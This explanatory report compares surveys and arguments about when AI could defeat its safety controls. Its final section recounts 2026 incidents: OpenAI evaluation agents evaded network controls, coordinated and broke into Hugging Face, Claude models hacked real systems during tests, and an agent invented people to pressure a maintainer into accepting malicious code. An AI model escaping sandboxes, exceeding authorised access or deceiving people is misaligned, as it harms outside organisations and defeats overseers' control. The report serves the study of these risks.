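AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those invited. All had published in the previous year at any of six leading conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of the technology and concede that they may have no particular skill at forecasting.

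The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. People who cite the survey for the 2047 date seldom mention the 10% chance by 2027.

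AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the new 50% date as 2042. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 of them.

Both rounds also asked respondents about something much closer to loss of control, the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the 2024 mean was about 18%. In one version of the question in the series, the specified cause is humans' inability to control future AI systems. That is close to the subject of this report, but respondents gave a probability rather than a date.

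Respondents to the 2023 survey also rated how likely it was that some AI systems would have certain traits by 2043, and they rated taking actions to attain power the least likely. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, 46% saw powerful AI with badly set goals as a reason for substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 83% said the same of AI making it easier to spread false information. These researchers therefore take the danger seriously but don't treat it as the most pressing one.

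### How wording and arithmetic move the date

AI Impacts asks about the same milestone in two ways. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, for example the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities, for example the chance within 20 years. A person with settled views would give matching answers to both.

In practice the two kinds of answer don't match. In 2023 the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (roughly 2040) for people who supplied years and 34 years away (roughly 2057) for people who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

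An even larger gap opens when researchers consider occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts calls the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people "full automation of labor". Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. The forecasts put the two more than half a century apart:

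| Survey round | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Before they reached the question about all occupations, respondents had already estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have considered physical work when answering about occupations but not about tasks, or pictured employers actually replacing staff. The instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted appeared only in the question about tasks.

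Nobody has settled which explanation is right. Forecasters can accurately cite either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, depending on whether they want an early or a late date. Treating either date as the field's considered opinion would be a mistake.

The date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose half the respondents are certain that the milestone will come before 2035 and the rest are certain it won't come before 2080. The average reaches 50% by 2035 and stays there until 2080, so the "middle" date could be any year in between, when nobody expects the milestone. Real answers overlap far more than this, but 2047 still need not be the date a typical researcher would give. Adamczewski (2024) points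 out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both involve judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports the median panelist's answer instead, so its dates would differ somewhat from those of AI Impacts even if both had asked the same people the same question.

### Who answers, and when

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the dates too early. But AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Several of the shortest forecasts come from such people, so underrepresenting them would make the dates too late. Nine in ten invited researchers did not reply, so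 it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Collecting the views of company insiders brings its own bias. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that two interviewees, Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, put the chance of human extinction at about a half and no less than 10%, respectively. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews show that some insiders are very worried but not how common that worry is.

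A more recent poll gave much earlier dates than either large series. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. This was probably a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives its results as nearly 40% for slowing down and 15.7% for a temporary pause, about 55% together. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the share among all AI researchers could be below half.

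Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the same researchers say AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expect it within five years. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming top professionals in every desk job. The definition probably explains part of the difference from the LEAP panel, and the small sample and later date may explain some of the rest.

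The results of a study by two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also point towards earlier dates. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing the others' reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI that acquires dangerous capabilities.

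The LEAP experts' odds work out at about 16% by 2031 for any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The MIT panel gave higher odds to a single category of risk over a period one year shorter. The panel's definition also covers damage to democracy and privacy, which some people may think has already begun, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Considering two dozen dangers one at a time may well leave experts more worried than answering one general question.

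Survey answers also become outdated. The AI Impacts respondents gave theirs 21 months before publication, and well before any of the 2026 incidents. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, which were a little over a year apart, the predicted date for machines doing every task moved five years earlier. If opinion has kept shifting at that pace, the same researchers might now name a year in the mid-2030s, but nobody has published a newer round.

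LEAP is more recent, but some of its forecasts looked outdated within weeks. In the spring round, the median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts gave their AGI dates in the same round, about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

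Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a forecast and change it at any time, avoids this delay. Its running forecast also gives recent entries more weight than old ones. But participants choose which questions to answer, so a shift in the forecast can mean either that people changed their minds or that different people answered.

### The question about controls

None of the published results above gives a date by which a model could defeat strict safety controls. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised loss of control with 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents it as one of the risks they weigh against the strategic pressure to deploy AI, but how heavily people weigh a risk doesn't show when they expect it. Anyone who cites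 a survey for the date of a bypass is therefore using a date for something else, usually human-level AI or mass harm.

Forecasts of human-level AI are a poor guide to when a strict bypass could happen. Escaping a well-built sandbox takes skill at finding software flaws, some planning, and perhaps the ability to deceive a monitor. An agent could have all of these abilities and still not count as AGI under LEAP's definition because it writes bad legal briefs or costs more than a human accountant. AI could therefore become capable of a bypass many years before 2050, whether or not it is inclined to attempt one.

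Human-level AI is a better guide to when people could irreversibly lose control. An AI system that people are trying to shut down has to pay for or steal hardware, keep it running, and respond to whatever they try next. This requires many more of the abilities in LEAP's definition. Human-level AI is still only a rough guide, because people could also lose control gradually to mediocre systems.

Mass harm is different from AI defeating its safety controls. LEAP's panelists most often expected the 50-death or $100 billion event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An error in the software that runs a power grid could kill hundreds of people while every safety control worked as intended. A model could also defeat all its controls, copy a file and stop, without causing any noticeable damage. The 62% figure measures how much harm experts expect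 from AI in general and provides almost no information about containment.

### The case for later dates

People who hold this view can still think there is a serious chance of disaster sooner. Yoshua Bengio has warned that the danger to humanity could come within about ten years. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him telling Canada's House of Commons in March that models that could "evade human control" were "on the horizon". In the same article, Hinton agrees that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". Someone who accepts that figure can still think disaster within the decade is unlikely, and can put the median date in the 2050s or decline to give one.

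The argument for a late median starts from the claim that an AI system would need general ability to escape for good, because people could exploit whatever it was bad at. Many researchers doubt that current methods lead to that. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics, and The Decoder summarized the result in the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Those answers predate the current generation of models, but in the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 52.4% still thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence did.

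Even if a breakthrough is necessary, it could come soon. In the Cybernews poll, about two thirds of the researchers thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, so at least some of those who consider a breakthrough necessary must expect it soon. The argument that a breakthrough is needed also applies mainly to loss of control and takeover. A strict bypass might need only one exceptional skill, and software security is among the skills in which AI has improved fastest.

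People who expect later dates also point out that AI is less reliable in real work than in tests. A benchmark gives the model a clear goal and a quick score, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that even AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether a change helped. This is one reason to doubt that AI will speed up its own development enough to bring the dates forward. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two, while specialists in AI forecasting gave 20%.

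Reliability matters more as operations get longer. The median LEAP expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Suppose an escape requires 20 such tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently. At 80% per task, an agent would complete the whole sequence about 1.2% of the time. If it could retry each failed task once, its success rate per task would rise to 96%, and it would complete the sequence 44% of the time.

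An escaping agent therefore benefits more from being able to recover from mistakes than from a modest gain in skill. A failed attempt to copy files may go unnoticed, so the agent can try again, but a failed attempt to steal an administrator's password may set off an alarm that leads people to isolate the machine. The view that AI is many years or decades away from defeating its safety controls is fairly convincing where monitoring is good and mistakes are easy to notice. It is much weaker for agents that run in large numbers with nobody watching, because some of them will succeed by luck.

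The remaining argument is that governments and companies will react to early warnings. Some LEAP panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gives a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that on 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can act quickly when it wants to.

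Limits on public release would do little about models that companies use only internally, which are the ones that worry Mills's sources most. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. A legislature might respond in time if a warning comes two years before the real danger, but probably not if it comes two months before. The clearest warning that controls are failing would be a strict bypass that people managed to contain. Someone who puts loss of control decades away because they expect institutions to learn from such bypasses should therefore expect the bypasses much sooner.

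## The view that no such date can be given

Some specialists conclude from forecasts ranging from a few months to 2098 that nobody knows enough to name a date. But the people usually described as sceptics make three separate claims. The first is that the published odds contain no real knowledge. The second is that forecasters misdescribe the event, because whether people keep control depends on institutions and defences as well as on the model. The third is that the danger is exaggerated or far away. Someone can hold any of these without the others. Saying that the danger is far away is itself a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no date can be given.

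### What the odds rest on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They republished the argument in September 2026, when such estimates were widely reported, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they conclude that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. Their best-known line, that forecasters of extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's, comes from the 2024 version and so predates all of the 2026 incidents.

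They object only to governments basing policy on estimated odds of human extinction from AI. They don't accuse the forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan himself advises the LEAP panel and thinks its work is extremely valuable.

According to the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a forecaster can try to convince a doubter by appealing to past frequencies, a theory, or personal judgement. Car insurers use the past frequency of accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro would have had precedents, such as failed negotiations or countries leaving international agreements.

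Extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably yield a very low chance of extinction, but only from existing AI.

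A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike end a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by guessing how many computations a brain performs. Even a correct estimate would not help predict whether people could control that AI.

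Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

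Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", and Narayanan and Kapoor would trust them over the AI experts if they had to choose. It is hard to see how anyone who is clueless about the risk could know which estimate is closer to it. All three seem to believe the risk is low, and a low estimate needs support just as a high one does.

### Why experience corrects the numbers so slowly

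People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a number because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't justify this trust when the events are rare. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that this less accurate forecaster would have the worse total score. Under another, it would take about a trillion.

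The figures are so large because she makes mistakes only about rare events, and her total score combines those forecasts with all her others. Someone who checked only her 1% forecasts would detect the mistakes much sooner. Suppose she gave 1% to 500 unrelated events that were practically impossible. If 1% were right, about five of them should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. So overestimates of rare events are detectable in principle, but nobody has 500 completed cases similar enough to an AI takeover for the result to be evidence about takeover. The lack of a reference class is therefore still a problem.

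Short deadlines don't supply much feedback either. Christiano's six-to-12-month warning will soon be past its date, but thezvi argues in *AI #194* that if 2027 is quiet, people who gave such warnings should lose only some of their credibility. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a reader is evenly split between a forecaster who gives takeover a 10% chance in the coming year and one who gives it 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the reader should favour the second forecaster by only 52% to 48%. Such a small change protects Christiano from unfair criticism, but sceptics complain about this same lack of feedback.

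Christiano concedes much of this, since he offers his own figures only as subjective opinions. He does not accept that this makes the risk small or that he should keep quiet about it. He and the two Princeton researchers describe the evidence in much the same way, but they disagree about how far to rely on a judgement that nobody can check.

### Events that people can forecast better

The argument about reference classes is most convincing for extinction and takeover. It is less convincing for a strict bypass, which is a much more ordinary event. Evaluators can put an agent behind working barriers hundreds of times and count the failures, and security teams have decades of experience with intruders who broke through several layers of defence. These precedents are imperfect, but they are much closer to a strict bypass than the industrial revolution is to extinction.

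Narayanan and Kapoor do approve of forecasting meaningful milestones. As an example of a milestone that isn't meaningful, they cite a Metaculus question about whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters on the site put the probability at 96%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defines parity by scores on graduate exams. A written criterion for a strict bypass would have less of this problem, because it would count failures of the controls themselves.

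Another partial solution is to forecast smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of humanity. Within a few years it will be clear whether the smaller losses have occurred, so those forecasts can be scored. The project puts the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

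Success in predicting small disasters may not carry over to large ones. It does for asteroids, because large and small ones obey the same physics, but a software error that causes a billion pounds of damage may have almost nothing in common with an AI system that resists shutdown.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) takes a sensible position between the two camps. He sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risk but no basis for presenting a four-year deadline as established science. In his view, researchers can analyze a risk without a historical frequency by studying mechanisms and testing components. But anyone forecasting extinction by 2030 has to argue separately that dangerous capabilities will exist, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that people will then die out. He also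 warns against multiplying guesses for steps that may be linked. For instance, a company that trains its models carelessly may also be careless about giving them access to its computers, and multiplying the separate odds would then understate the overall risk.

### Control as a property of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the assumption behind many of the dates, that a model will become more intelligent until nobody can control it. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, while people and organisations stay in control and a growing share of human work consists of supervising AI.

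They distinguish between inventing a better AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but its use spreads slowly, especially where mistakes do serious harm. For example, a sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads.

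If this is right, a very capable model could gain control of hospitals, power grids or weapons only if people connected it to them. Regulators could step in during that process, as they did when they curbed automated trading after the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010. A graph of rising intelligence would therefore leave out much of what determines whether people lose control.

Safety engineers have long thought about accidents in this way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one of their methods to AI. Analysts using the method model people, organisations and machines as a single structure in which some parts control others, and look for places where that control could break down. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay in the same tradition, describes loss of control as "less of a single decisive moment and more of an unfolding process".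 Such a process has no natural date, but a forecaster can choose a threshold, such as the first time operators try to shut a system down and permanently fail.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as arguing this because any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he doesn't need this idea of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans.

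Pinker's argument is a good one against anyone who treats a superintelligence as able to do anything. It is weaker against a forecast of strict bypass, which may take only one exceptional skill. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and very harmful when it dominates public debate. His objection is also weaker against such a forecast, because people can predict whether isolation and monitoring will hold without using the term.

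The events of summer 2026 weakened part of the institutional argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had placed most of the risk in deployment, where slow adoption gives people time to react, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

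They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, provided companies and governments invest in it. They also think the break-in supports their expectation of gradual change, because the behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring, although agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the evidence.

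If control depends on institutions, then evidence that they neglect basic precautions is a reason to expect failures sooner. The institutional argument shows that nobody can predict the date from a model's capabilities alone, but it doesn't show that the date is far off. It doesn't rule out forecasting either, since superforecasters have a record on things like budgets, laws and company policies.

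### LeCun, Marcus and Huang

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs the company AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Forlini (2026) reports his view of the risk under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. This is a confident prediction, and he gives several reasons for it.

His main argument is technical. At a lecture in Paris on 16 September, he said that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). These models learn mostly by predicting the next word. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the physical world to anticipate what will happen, and he is trying to build one at AMI Labs. He may well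 be right, but he also has a commercial interest in the rival approach failing.

In Seoul on 12 October, he also argued that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also holds that a wish to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. This answers the fear of a machine that wants power for its own sake, but not Christiano's argument that takeover needs only an agent that protects a score it has cheated to get.

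LeCun blames the summer's incidents on what Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, calls leaky sandboxes. El Destape's *Está delirando* gives a fuller account, in which LeCun says that the agents did what their makers had designed them to do and that better security could have prevented the incidents. He worries more that large companies will shape regulation to keep out new competitors.

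LeCun said in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software weakens his case on strict bypass, where software skill matters. His doubts about AI's grasp of the physical world count mainly against a takeover, which would require AI systems to run factories and power stations without people.

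Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies' claims, is much more worried than LeCun. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 but says that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made its many real risks worse. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of "dangerous thought processes" at two leading companies disconcerting and plausible.

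Marcus also argues that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. This objection is fair when a software engineer gives odds on an engineered plague, but it is weaker when the same engineer judges whether an agent can get past a monitor, which is much closer to their own work.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is often grouped with people who hold this view. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes him as a leading voice against a slowdown and in favour of light regulation. Neither position implies a date. A person could oppose a slowdown because they think the danger is remote, that a slowdown would help China, or that it wouldn't work. A slowdown would also cost Nvidia money, since most AI companies use its chips. Huang's opposition is therefore little evidence of when AI could defeat its controls.

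### Deciding without a date

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose spending $100 billion would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. On cost alone, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A minister who says nobody knows the odds still acts as if they were above 2% by approving the spending, or below 2% by rejecting it.

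Narayanan and Kapoor answer that cost isn't the only consideration. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so those who want restrictions must first justify their numbers. They also worry about multiplying an unreliable probability by an enormous loss. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify halting AI development. They compare the most extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small the chance that God exists.

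This is a good reason to demand more evidence for coercive laws than for voluntary precautions. But the two also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepted their principle that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

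The sceptics propose resilience instead, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from disasters, whatever the odds. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* uses pandemics as its example. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did too little, and even after Covid they funded only a fraction of what was needed. According to the essay, cybersecurity is in a worse state because the profession has no habit of modelling catastrophes. So the two sceptics think Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet deserves study, although they find his wording somewhat hyperbolic.

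People who disagree completely about dates can still support better defences, because these would help against a careless company's agents, criminals and hostile states alike. In 2025 Kapoor, a sceptic, and some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* found a lot to agree on. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out their shared priorities for near-term policy. It also gives a dated forecast, their shared expectation that AI will remain unsuitable for jobs requiring very high reliability through at least 2029.

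Some kinds of resilience depend more than they seem to on how likely a catastrophe is. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) wants powerful AI to be widely available, so that defenders everywhere can use it to secure their own systems and different AIs can check one another. He said he would change his mind if he believed that a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Wide access is a good policy if that risk is tiny, but it could be disastrous otherwise, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

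Even uncontroversial defences compete for money and time. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan called for urgent action on cybersecurity because they think agents might soon make widespread attacks possible. "Soon" is a rough date, and it affects what defenders should do. A hospital with a year to prepare should patch its exposed systems and practise working without them, while one with 15 years could replace its old software.

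## What the incidents of 2026 show about existing controls

How long defenders have depends partly on how much of the predicted event has already happened. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things they weren't authorised to do, and at OpenAI they got through a barrier that the company had tested and switched on. None of the main incident reports describes a model getting past a full set of working controls, or agents that people could no longer shut down. But in most of these cases several controls were off or missing, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well a full set would work.

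### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet, and separate network controls blocked outgoing connections. However, all the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

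OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions that models receive in its products, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

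On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got around them through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

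Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on several earlier chances OpenAI had to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert from a security tool to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let the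 cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separately studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

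More than half the agents on the message board went on to attack another company. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and were not typical, because most of them had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the hidden text, but it didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

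The three researchers on METR's investigation spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the planned repairs, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Most of what outsiders know about which controls were running in July therefore comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's account is more believable because it is unflattering, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

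### Tests with the internet open

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the internet open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual filters and misuse monitoring, though the models had been through their normal safety training.

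In the worst incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. Another model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model compromised one company's web application after scanning roughly 9,000 targets.

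The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until July. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic investigated with Irregular, whose test environment was part of the problem, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the agents internet access (see the first section). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

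AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it, and only narrowly. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. No monitor was watching the evaluation itself. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI did its own investigation and said it also intended to bring in METR.

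Another outside tester reported incidents on the same day as AISI. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some of the hacking attempts the two testers uncovered had compromised other organisations' systems.

### The September training run

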